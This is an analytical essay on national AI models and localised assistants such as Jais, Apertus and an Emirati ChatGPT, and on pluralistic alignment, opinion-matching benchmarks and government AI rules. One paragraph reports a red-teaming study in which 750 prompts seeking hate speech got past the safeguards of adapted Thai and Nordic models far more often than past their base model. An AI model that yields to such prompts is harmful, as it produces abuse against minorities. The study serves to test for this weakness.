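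Jais, a family of Arabic and English models from the United Arab Emirates, dates from 2023. Zhang and colleagues included its second generation in their comparison of English and local languages. A model that answered half of the questions about Arab culture correctly in English would get about 69% right in Arabic if it followed the average for the Emirati models, and about 47% if it followed the average for all the other models.

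After the researchers subtracted general language ability, the Emirati models' local knowledge advantage was still 1.25, compared with 0.65 for the others. Models from China and France also had a larger advantage in their home languages.

These figures compare each model's results across languages, so they don't show that Jais has more knowledge of the Arab world than GPT or Gemini. They do suggest that building a model in a region can make local knowledge easier to access in the local language.

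### Comparisons with GPT-4o

Chae and colleagues tested directly whether national models know their own countries better than foreign ones. They gave ten models between 100 and 227 multiple-choice questions about each of six countries, in that country's language. The questions came from sources such as citizenship tests, school exams and online quizzes. The table shows the percentage that the national models and GPT-4o answered correctly:

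| Country | National model | National model's score | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Qwen2-72B | 85.3 | 81.7 |
| France | Mistral-123B | 95.2 | 98.1 |
| South Korea | HyperClovaX | 71.7 | 87.6 |
| Thailand | Typhoon-Llama3-8B | 45.8 | 72.7 |
| Norway | Nordic-Llama3-8B | 61.4 | 95.0 |

Qwen, the Chinese model, was the only one that won, by about four questions. The questions it answered came from C-Eval, a public test that Alibaba uses to promote its models, so some of them may have been in Qwen's training data. A version of Qwen2 with a tenth as many parameters got the same score, which is unusual for a test of knowledge.

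The Thai and Nordic models have only 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o is presumably much larger, so it is fairer to compare them with Llama 3 8B, the model both teams started from. Llama 3 8B scored 47.1% on Thailand and 62.4% on Norway. The adapted models scored slightly lower, by about three questions on Thailand and one on Norway, so the test gave no sign that adaptation had added knowledge about either country. The Nordic model was also developed in Sweden, which makes Norway an imperfect test of it.

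The Korean results offer some support for national models. Of the six small models in the test, Exaone, from the Korean company LG, scored highest on Korean questions, with 44.8% compared with 37.9% for Llama 3 8B. But Exaone was only about three questions ahead of the small Chinese model.

The researchers also asked 15 native speakers to rate longer answers without knowing which model had written them. For advice on Korean customs, GPT-4o scored 4.8 out of 5 for cultural fit and HyperClovaX, from the Korean company Naver, scored 4.3. When the models continued a passage from a Korean novel, HyperClovaX scored 4.7 and GPT-4o scored 4.3. If only three people rated the continuations, as the scores suggest, one point from one rater would explain that difference.

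Adaptation may also have undone some of the original model's safety training. The researchers tried to get around the models' safeguards with 750 prompts, some of which sought hate speech or discrimination. The prompts succeeded 15.6% of the time with Llama 3 8B, and two to three times as often with the Thai and Nordic versions. A government could therefore end up with a national model that is better at the language but easier to use against minorities.

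All of these models are now outdated, and newer national models may compare better or worse. The test also covered no country in Africa or Latin America. Still, a government should want to see an outside comparison like this before it claims that its model understands the country best.

Zhang and colleagues found a more encouraging result when they tested five adapted models, two for Greek and one each for Polish, Persian and Arabic. All five answered local questions better in the local language than in English, while general models on average did about as well or worse in the local language. After subtracting general language ability, the researchers found that the Greek and Polish models were 0.32 to 0.44 above the average for general models, but the Persian and Arabic ones were 0.16 below it.

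The researchers conclude that adaptation added local knowledge for Greek and Polish but mostly improved the language for Persian and Arabic. That may be right, but they compared each adapted model with an average of other models rather than with the model it was built from, so some of the difference could have existed before the adaptation.

There is less evidence on stereotypes and viewpoint. Poland's national model did not favour Warsaw in the AlgorithmWatch test, and Mistral's model rated Emmanuel Macron no higher than other models did. These are small tests, but they suggest that a model doesn't pick up a country's point of view just because people there built it.

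### Adapting ChatGPT instead

A country can also ask a foreign company to adapt its assistant. In 2023, Iceland's government and the Icelandic language technology company Miðeind worked with OpenAI to improve GPT-4's Icelandic. Volunteers rated the model's answers so that it could learn from their corrections. Iceland wanted to keep its language in use as people moved to AI tools, so the project focused much more on language quality than on viewpoint.

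OpenAI turned such partnerships into a programme, OpenAI for Countries, in May 2025, aiming for ten projects in the first phase. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) noted that one of the big questions was how far the company would customise ChatGPT. The programme offers little help to a country that wants independence from American technology. The first principle in its security document is to extend and maintain OpenAI's technology leadership, and another is to keep the most advanced AI infrastructure in America.

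OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) allows a local version of ChatGPT to use different language or tone, but not to change the substance or balance of the facts. ChatGPT must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why if a law requires it to leave something out. OpenAI has been trying out localisation with a version for students in Estonia that includes the local curriculum.

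Under this rule, a Kyrgyz version could explain fractions with prices from a Bishkek market, but it couldn't leave out Tajikistan's account of a border dispute just because Kyrgyz officials wanted it to. The exception for legal requirements is much harder to reconcile with the rest. If a country bans criticism of its ruler, an answer that omits such criticism is less balanced even with a notice attached, though the notice at least tells readers to look elsewhere.

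A project in the United Arab Emirates could soon test the rule. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026), OpenAI is working with the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 on an Emirati version of ChatGPT. It would use post-training to teach an existing model the local dialect and content restrictions that fit Emirati law. eWeek cites a report by the news site Semafor, in which a person involved said a key goal was to "project a political line consistent with the monarchy's".

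The finished assistant would break OpenAI's published rule if it presented the monarchy's position as plain fact, but not if it only left out what the law forbids and said so. Whether the rule applies may also depend on who offers the product, because it covers services that OpenAI provides directly to consumers. OpenAI has separately committed never to use system messages, the hidden instructions that a model receives before a conversation, to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. But this project reportedly relies on post-training.

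Outside auditors could check the result fairly easily, because OpenAI plans to keep the global ChatGPT available in the Emirates. They could ask both versions the same questions in Arabic and compare the answers. Because the local version starts from the same kind of model, this would isolate the effect of localisation better than comparing ChatGPT with Jais.

### Does it matter if few people use them?

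A national model can do little for a country's image if people keep asking ChatGPT. An EPFL AI Center survey of 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland, conducted for a citizens' assembly in November 2025, found that ChatGPT was the most widely used AI tool, at 70%. The Swiss model Apertus was only two months old at the time, but foreigners who ask about Switzerland have even less reason than residents to choose it.

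Apertus had passed four million downloads by September 2026, according to Ibrahim. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one person can download a model several times and never run it. Oleg Lavrovsky, the project's community lead, knew of at least 70 organisations or projects using Apertus. SEA-LION's numbers look smaller. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION v4* page shows a figure next to each model, probably its monthly downloads, and these range from under a hundred to about three thousand.

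Quality is part of the reason. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. The Zurich agency Liip tested Apertus for a service that answers residents' questions about the city, and said it hadn't yet used the model for clients. Its main concern was that the sources the system found didn't always support the answers. Some errors came from the search software, though. One answer about Zurich's population was wrong partly because the search had missed the newest figures.

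The builders reply that they never meant to compete with ChatGPT. They see Apertus as a foundation for other people's products, and it has had some success as one. Besides SEA-LION, the non-profit initiative Current AI chose it for a public chatbot, according to EPFL AI Center's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*. The Basel news site Bajour uses it to search years of debates in the cantonal parliament. So people may read text that Apertus helped produce without having heard of it.

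Supporters can also argue that a national project improves other companies' models by producing data and tests. The argument is a good one for tests. The Thai questions that Chae and colleagues used came from the developers of Typhoon, the Thai national model. GPT-4o did much better on them than Typhoon, but OpenAI or anyone else can still use them to find out what a model doesn't know about Thailand. Without such tests, a company may not notice that a new model is worse than the previous one on a small country.

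The case for data is weaker, at least for Apertus. Most of its pretraining text came from public collections that any developer could already download. The Romansh examples added to what was available, but it isn't clear that any leading company has trained a model on them.

Some communities also don't want outside companies to have their data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built speech recognition for the Māori language from recordings that community members contributed, and it restricts who may use them so that Māori people benefit. A project like this can serve its community well but do little to change how ChatGPT describes Māori life.

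If a small country mainly wants assistants to describe it accurately, training a model from scratch is an expensive way to do that. Native speakers could write a good set of test questions in a few hundred hours, and the country could also publish local text that any developer may use. These efforts depend on foreign companies caring about the results, which a small country can't count on. A national model is easier to justify if the government also wants control of computing or a safe place for confidential documents, as Ticino did, because those benefits don't depend on how many people stop using ChatGPT.

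## Whether a model should hold a national perspective

OpenAI is reportedly adapting ChatGPT to the dialect and laws of the United Arab Emirates, and Apertus's developers trained it on a charter of Swiss values. Both projects aim to give a model a national perspective. But people use that phrase for different things, from knowing how Kyrgyz cooks make noodles to repeating what the Kyrgyz government says about its borders. People disagree about the alignment target, meaning the values, opinions or rules that developers train a model to match.

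### Four meanings of the phrase

| Meaning | A question about Kyrgyzstan | What the answer should match |
|---|---|---|
| Local knowledge and language | How do people make beshbarmak? | The facts, in natural Kyrgyz |
| Residents' opinions | Should schools teach more in Kyrgyz and less in Russian? | What residents think, including how far they disagree |
| Local law and manners | May a visitor fly a drone? How should one address an older person? | The law and the custom |
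| The government's position | Who started the 2022 fighting on the Tajik border? | Official statements |

Few people object to a model having local knowledge. A model that knows more about Kyrgyz food is more accurate, which helps a reader in Canada as much as one in Bishkek. But a model doesn't need to share Kyrgyz opinions to be accurate, just as a good anthropologist can describe a country's views on marriage without holding them.

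Opinion and law can also differ, because a majority may disapprove of something that is legal. And a model can describe a law without adopting the government's view. An assistant should tell a user in Thailand that insulting the king is a crime, but that doesn't mean it should praise the king or hide criticism of him from somebody in Canada.

Projects often combine these aims. In the Emirati project, using the local dialect is easy to defend, but adopting the monarchy's political line needs a separate justification.

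### The case for a national perspective

One argument for a national perspective draws on the political philosopher David Miller's *On Nationality* (1995), which holds that a national community should be able to decide together on matters that mainly concern itself. Countries already decide what their schools teach and what their public broadcasters are for. An assistant that helps Estonian pupils with history homework does some of the work of a school, so Estonians have a reasonable claim to a say in how it explains the Soviet occupation.

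The claim is strongest for services that a state runs or pays for. It gives Kyrgyzstan no authority over what an assistant tells a Canadian about Kyrgyzstan. The claim also depends on the people having a real say. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, gives the right of self-determination to "all peoples", and a ministry that nobody can vote out is poorly placed to claim that right on a people's behalf.

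Supporters can also point out that models already have a perspective. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) cites several studies in which models leaned towards male, white, American, liberal and wealthy views. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls the preferences that developers may build in when they treat values as uniform the "Silicon Valley default". Skipping post-training wouldn't solve this. Three American advocacy groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), have argued that a model without it isn't neutral or accurate either. A Kyrgyz user may well ask why a model's outlook should be Californian if some outlook is unavoidable.

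That is a good reason to change the default, but a developer could do so by having the model present more views instead of replacing American views with Kyrgyz ones. To justify replacing them, one would have to show that Kyrgyz users are better off hearing mainly their compatriots' views than a wider range, and the existence of an American default doesn't show that.

Another argument concerns fairness to the people who know a place. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker described ways of wronging someone as a person who knows things. A listener may give a speaker too little credit because of prejudice, or a group may lack words for its own experience because it had little part in shaping the shared vocabulary. Software isn't prejudiced in the ordinary sense, but an assistant that follows the English page over the Russian one because it is in English similarly gives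 the local writer too little credit.

The remedy for this injustice is to give local witnesses the weight they deserve. This is a reason to cite Kyrgyz journalists, historians and cooks, but not the Kyrgyz government's press releases, because a government can ignore its own citizens' testimony as easily as a foreigner can.

### Objections and replies

The simplest objection to giving a model a national perspective is that only a country's residents have opinions, and they disagree. A model that presents "the Kyrgyz view" of Russian-language schooling has to leave out what many Kyrgyz people think. The best reply is that a perspective can include the disagreement, so the model can report how opinion divides instead of picking a side. This works for residents' opinions but not for the government's position, because a government is meant to have one official position.

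Minorities make the problem harder. About one in seven people in Kyrgyzstan is an ethnic Uzbek, and a model that matched national opinion would mostly reflect the views of non-Uzbeks. Some peoples are also spread across several countries. Kurds live mainly in Turkey, Iraq, Iran and Syria, and if each country had its own model, all four could portray Kurds as a local minority and fail to show that they are one people.

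One could reply that the nation need not be the unit. Sorensen and colleagues allow a model to combine several attributes, such as being Uzbek, a woman and a resident of Osh. But they warn that broad categories hide differences among the people they describe, while there may be too little evidence about narrow ones. A survey of 1,000 people in Kyrgyzstan would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points on a question that splits opinion 60 to 40. It would include about 140 Uzbeks, and the margin for them would be about 8 points.

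Governments may also take control of the process. In countries with little press freedom, models already tend to describe the authorities more favourably in the national language, and an official national perspective could give that slant public money and legal force. Supporters can answer that companies are open to pressure too, and that a country could give the job to an independent body, as many do with public broadcasting. That answer is fair for Switzerland, whose charter anyone can read and criticise, but weak for a country where the government appoints the broadcaster's managers and jails its critics.

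The most serious objection to the government's position is about truth. Whether Russia shelled the Ukrainian monastery doesn't depend on the user's nationality. Some questions, however, leave out the country they are about. "When should my baby have the measles vaccine?" has different correct answers in different countries, and an assistant that correctly fills in the country isn't bending the facts to suit a nation. Countries may also reasonably care about different facts, so a Kyrgyz history lesson can spend more time on the 1916 uprising against Russian rule than a Canadian one does. But choosing what to emphasise can also mislead, because a lesson made entirely of true sentences could still leave out every crime by one side.

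### Three ways to treat a country split 60 to 40

Pluralistic alignment means training or designing models to reflect many viewpoints instead of a single one. Sorensen and colleagues define three forms of it. Suppose 60% of a country's residents think shops should close on Sundays and 40% think they should be free to open:

- A model with *Overton pluralism* presents both views in one answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", a term in political science for the range of ideas the public accepts at a given time.
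- A model with *steerable pluralism* takes the view the user selects. Somebody preparing for a debate can ask for the case for Sunday opening and get it.
- A model with *distributional pluralism* answers in the same proportions as the population. If 1,000 people ask, about 600 hear that shops should close and about 400 hear that they should be free to open.

Matching the proportions of opinion in a population is useful for simulating a survey, but it would be an odd way to give advice. Each user would hear one side, chosen at random, and could get the opposite answer by asking again. Sorensen and colleagues point out that such a model would also repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them. They add that it isn't clear which population ChatGPT's answers should match.

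Steering leaves the choice of perspective to the user, unless someone else makes it first. A government could have a perspective written into a product's hidden instructions, and the government would then be steering the model. Someone also has to decide which views users may select, since few developers would offer one that calls for violence against a minority.

Presenting both views seems the best default for Sunday shopping, but the developer has to decide which views are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. They distinguish these from correct answers, which can be conclusively verified or which the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would accept. Popularity is a poor test in a country with a controlled press, because a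 falsehood can count as reasonable once state television has repeated it often enough for many people to believe it. A developer would have to check for a verifiable answer first and consider opinion only if there isn't one.

A model can also present both views and report how many people hold each. Sorensen and colleagues suggested this as a remedy for false balance, but noted that the models of the time struggled to express degrees of support. Researchers have since tried to train the behaviour directly. An earlier system combined a main model with several community-specific models and used another model to merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for training a single small model to present several perspectives.

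Ordinary post-training is closer to majority rule. Developers often train a model towards the answers that people rate highest on average, which, as Sorensen and colleagues put it, treats human variation as noise. They describe an alternative in which a jury rates the answers and the developer chooses how much to protect the least satisfied members:

welfare = (average of rating^(1 − α))^(1 ÷ (1 − α))

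The higher α is, the more the unhappy members count. At α = 1 the formula becomes the geometric mean, and as α grows without limit only the lowest rating matters.

In the Sunday example, suppose the majority gives a 10 to an answer that only defends closing, the minority gives that answer a 2, and everyone gives a balanced answer a 6.

| How the developer combines the ratings | One-sided answer | Balanced answer |
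|---|---|---|
| Plain average (α = 0) | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Geometric mean (α = 1) | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| Lowest rating only (α = ∞) | 2.0 | 6.0 |

With a plain average, the one-sided answer scores highest even though 40% of the country dislikes it. A government could therefore survey its residents honestly, train a model on the results and still end up with a model that reflects the majority's views. Changing α protects the minority but can give a small group of extremists a veto, so choosing α is a political decision that somebody should make in public.

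### How well models match national opinion

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions that pollsters had already asked people in many countries. Most come from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, put the questions to one of the company's models, recorded the probability it gave each option, and compared these with the share of each country's respondents who chose that option:

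similarity = 1 − Jensen–Shannon distance, averaged over the questions

The distance is 0 when the two sets of percentages are identical and, on the usual scale, 1 when they don't overlap at all. It penalises certainty heavily. In our country, where 60% say shops should close on Sundays, a model would get these distances:

| Share of the model's answers for closing | Distance from the country |
|---|---|
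| 60% | 0 |
| 50% | 0.09 |
| 40% | 0.17 |
| 100% | 0.49 |

When similarity is measured by comparing distributions of answers, a model that leans slightly towards the minority's view can count as much closer to a country than one that always gives the majority's view. That makes sense for measuring distributional pluralism, but a low similarity doesn't necessarily mean that a model disagrees with most residents.

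By default, the model's answers were closest to the opinions of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When it was asked in Russian, Chinese or Turkish, its answers still weren't closest to those of people who speak those languages. This is compatible with the later finding that models describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese, because most of the survey questions weren't about particular governments and the two findings come from different models.

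Naming a country in the question had a larger effect. When the researchers asked how someone from China or Russia would respond, the model's answers moved closest to opinion in that country. But in one example, the request produced a stereotype that the survey contradicts. In the survey, 42.1% of Russians called sex between unmarried adults morally acceptable and about 31% called it unacceptable, the same share as in the United States. Answering as a Russian, the model gave "unacceptable" a probability of 73.9% and "acceptable" 0.5%. Its explanation was that Russians tend to hold conservative views, and it mentioned Orthodox Christian morality.

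The model was also far more certain than people are. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans, 48.7% of people in Turkey and 83.1% of Russians chose the economy. So on this question the model was far from American opinion too.

Sorensen and colleagues used the same questions to find out what post-training does. They compared models before and after it, with opinion in three countries as the reference. The table gives the distances for two pairs:

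| Country | Gemma 7B, before | Gemma 7B, after | Llama 2 13B, before | Llama 2 13B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Japan | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Germany | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

Post-training moved the models away from public opinion in all three countries by similar amounts. The same happened with every other pair of models on these questions, although the change was small for GPT-3, where the researchers couldn't confirm that they were comparing two stages of the same model. After post-training, both models in the table were about twice as far from American opinion as Japanese opinion was (0.26).

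The phrase "American default" is therefore only partly right. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested gave answers closer to those of Americans than to those of most other people, but a larger problem for the models in the table was that they gave a single answer where people disagree. Retraining them on Japanese preferences could change that answer without making their responses any more varied.

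All of these models are now outdated, so the figures are weak evidence about current assistants. A multiple-choice test also can't give credit for an answer that explains several views, which an assistant might give if it didn't have to choose a letter.

More recent work clarifies what a better test would need. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that any measure of national opinion is an estimate, subject to survey error. It also warns that telling a model a nationality can change its answers without making them represent that nationality faithfully, as in the Russian example. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* describes closer cultural alignment as a popular use of steering, and notes that models before post-training are somewhat aligned with the opinions in their training text. Those opinions come from people who publish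 online, however, and for Kyrgyzstan they may differ a good deal from those of residents.

### What governments require

China has the most direct rule. Article 4 of its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires providers and users of these services to adhere to "core socialist values" and prohibits them from inciting subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system. Companies that comply with this local law must therefore follow part of the government's position.

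The Measures exempt services that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so they allow a Chinese developer to give foreign users a model without these limits. But training two versions costs money, and any limits a model learned in training remain when someone downloads it. DeepSeek's models still favoured the Chinese authorities when the Oversight Board ran them on servers mostly in the United States, though the Measures may not be the reason.

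The United States has addressed the matter through federal purchasing. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions accurately and admitting uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A vendor can comply by disclosing such things as the model's hidden instructions or its evaluations. The order does not cover private sales, and the government can make exceptions for national security systems.

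These principles would sensibly allow an openly declared national perspective on Sunday shopping, but not a false account of a border clash. But the order is less neutral than its principles, because it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts involved. A developer that trained its model to stop warning users about Algerians could say the change made the model more accurate, but might wonder whether a federal buyer would see it as ideology.

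The Federal Trade Commission's proposal against secret ideological distortion would go further by covering products sold to the public. The FTC's draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies the existing ban on deceptive business practices to companies that market AI. The draft follows from a second executive order, signed in December 2025, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026). The FTC also objects to state laws, such as Colorado's, that it believes push companies to alter their models' output.

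Whether such distortion deceives customers depends on what they expect. According to the law firm Steptoe, the draft presumes that customers expect accuracy unless a company has disclosed otherwise, and cites a figure that consumers accept AI answers without further checking over 90% of the time. A company could apparently sell a model with a Kyrgyz outlook as long as it disclosed that outlook.

It is less clear what the FTC would count as accurate. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says accuracy could mean that a model reflects its training data, even if the data is skewed, or that developers should make the data reflect reality. If most of the text about Kyrgyzstan is about yurts, for example, a developer that adds material on Bishkek's offices and universities would be distorting the model under the first reading and correcting it under the second.

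Critics with quite different politics say the FTC shouldn't judge truth at all. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth, and the libertarian Cato Institute warns of a broad intrusion into free expression. Calvert adds that all but one of the draft's examples are hypothetical. Digital Policy Alert (2026) reports that the FTC closed its consultation on 31 July and was then processing the comments. Companies therefore can't yet treat the draft as settled policy.

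The American rules are much less restrictive than the Chinese rule, since they require no loyalty to the government and a company can largely satisfy them through disclosure. But in both countries, officials would decide which departures from their idea of truth or values count as a fault. The FTC's chairman also gave the policy on objectivity a national aim, saying that the final version should advance President Trump's goal of expanding America's global dominance in AI.

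### What developers promise

Developers' policies roughly correspond to different forms of pluralism. Anthropic trains Claude to be "politically even-handed", and its models often answer political questions with several perspectives, which is close to Overton pluralism. xAI aims to "maximize" user control, which is closer to steering. Of the four meanings, OpenAI's rule for local versions of ChatGPT encourages local knowledge and manners and discourages the government's position, except where a law requires the assistant to leave something out.

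All these policies are vague about that exception. The Oversight Board notes that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all tell users not to break local laws. That is a reasonable request, but it doesn't settle what a model should do when a person in Australia asks for a poem mocking the Thai king, which is legal in Australia but a crime in Thailand. The Board says it is unclear how the companies handle such conflicts or which principles they apply.

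### Human rights law as a floor

The Oversight Board proposes international human rights law as the common standard. A country or a company could adapt a model in many ways, but the model couldn't protect speech less than that law does. Article 19 of the ICCPR protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information, and the UN committee that interprets the treaty considers laws that punish criticism of the authorities incompatible with it. So the Thai law against insulting the king wouldn't justify a model's refusal in Brisbane or, if the standard is applied strictly, in Bangkok.

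Because the treaty binds only states, the Board applies the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights to companies. Under these principles, a business facing conflicting demands should look for ways to honour internationally recognised rights. The Board wants AI companies to disclose government requests, publish a policy on demands that conflict with these rights, and name the country and the restriction in their notices to users.

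It also points to the example of social media companies, which block a post only in the country concerned when they can't avoid a bad law. A developer could similarly limit an assistant's answers about the king only for users in Thailand. That would at least prevent what the Board and Suzor call "censorship-by-proxy", the spread of one country's speech limits to users elsewhere. This approach works for a product that a company runs itself, but not for a restriction trained into a model that anyone can download.

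Some governments will object that this floor is also a foreign perspective. China has signed the ICCPR but not ratified it, and Saudi Arabia has done neither. The objection has some force against a company that enforces the treaty selectively, for example by resisting Saudi demands while quietly accepting American ones. It is weaker as a defence of censorship in the name of self-determination, because Article 1 of the same treaty protects that right, and people who can't criticise their government can hardly decide together what their assistant should tell them. Article 27 also protects minorities' right to enjoy their own culture and use their own language, which limits what a majority may do with a national model.

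Article 19 sets a minimum standard that still leaves most questions about portrayal open. It allows some restrictions, for example to protect national security or other people's reputations, and governments tend to read those exceptions broadly. It protects describing Kyrgyzstan as a land of yurts as much as writing about its software companies, and it doesn't require an assistant to know about either. It would stop the Kyrgyz and Tajik governments from forbidding each other's accounts of the fighting at their border, but someone would still have to find out what happened.
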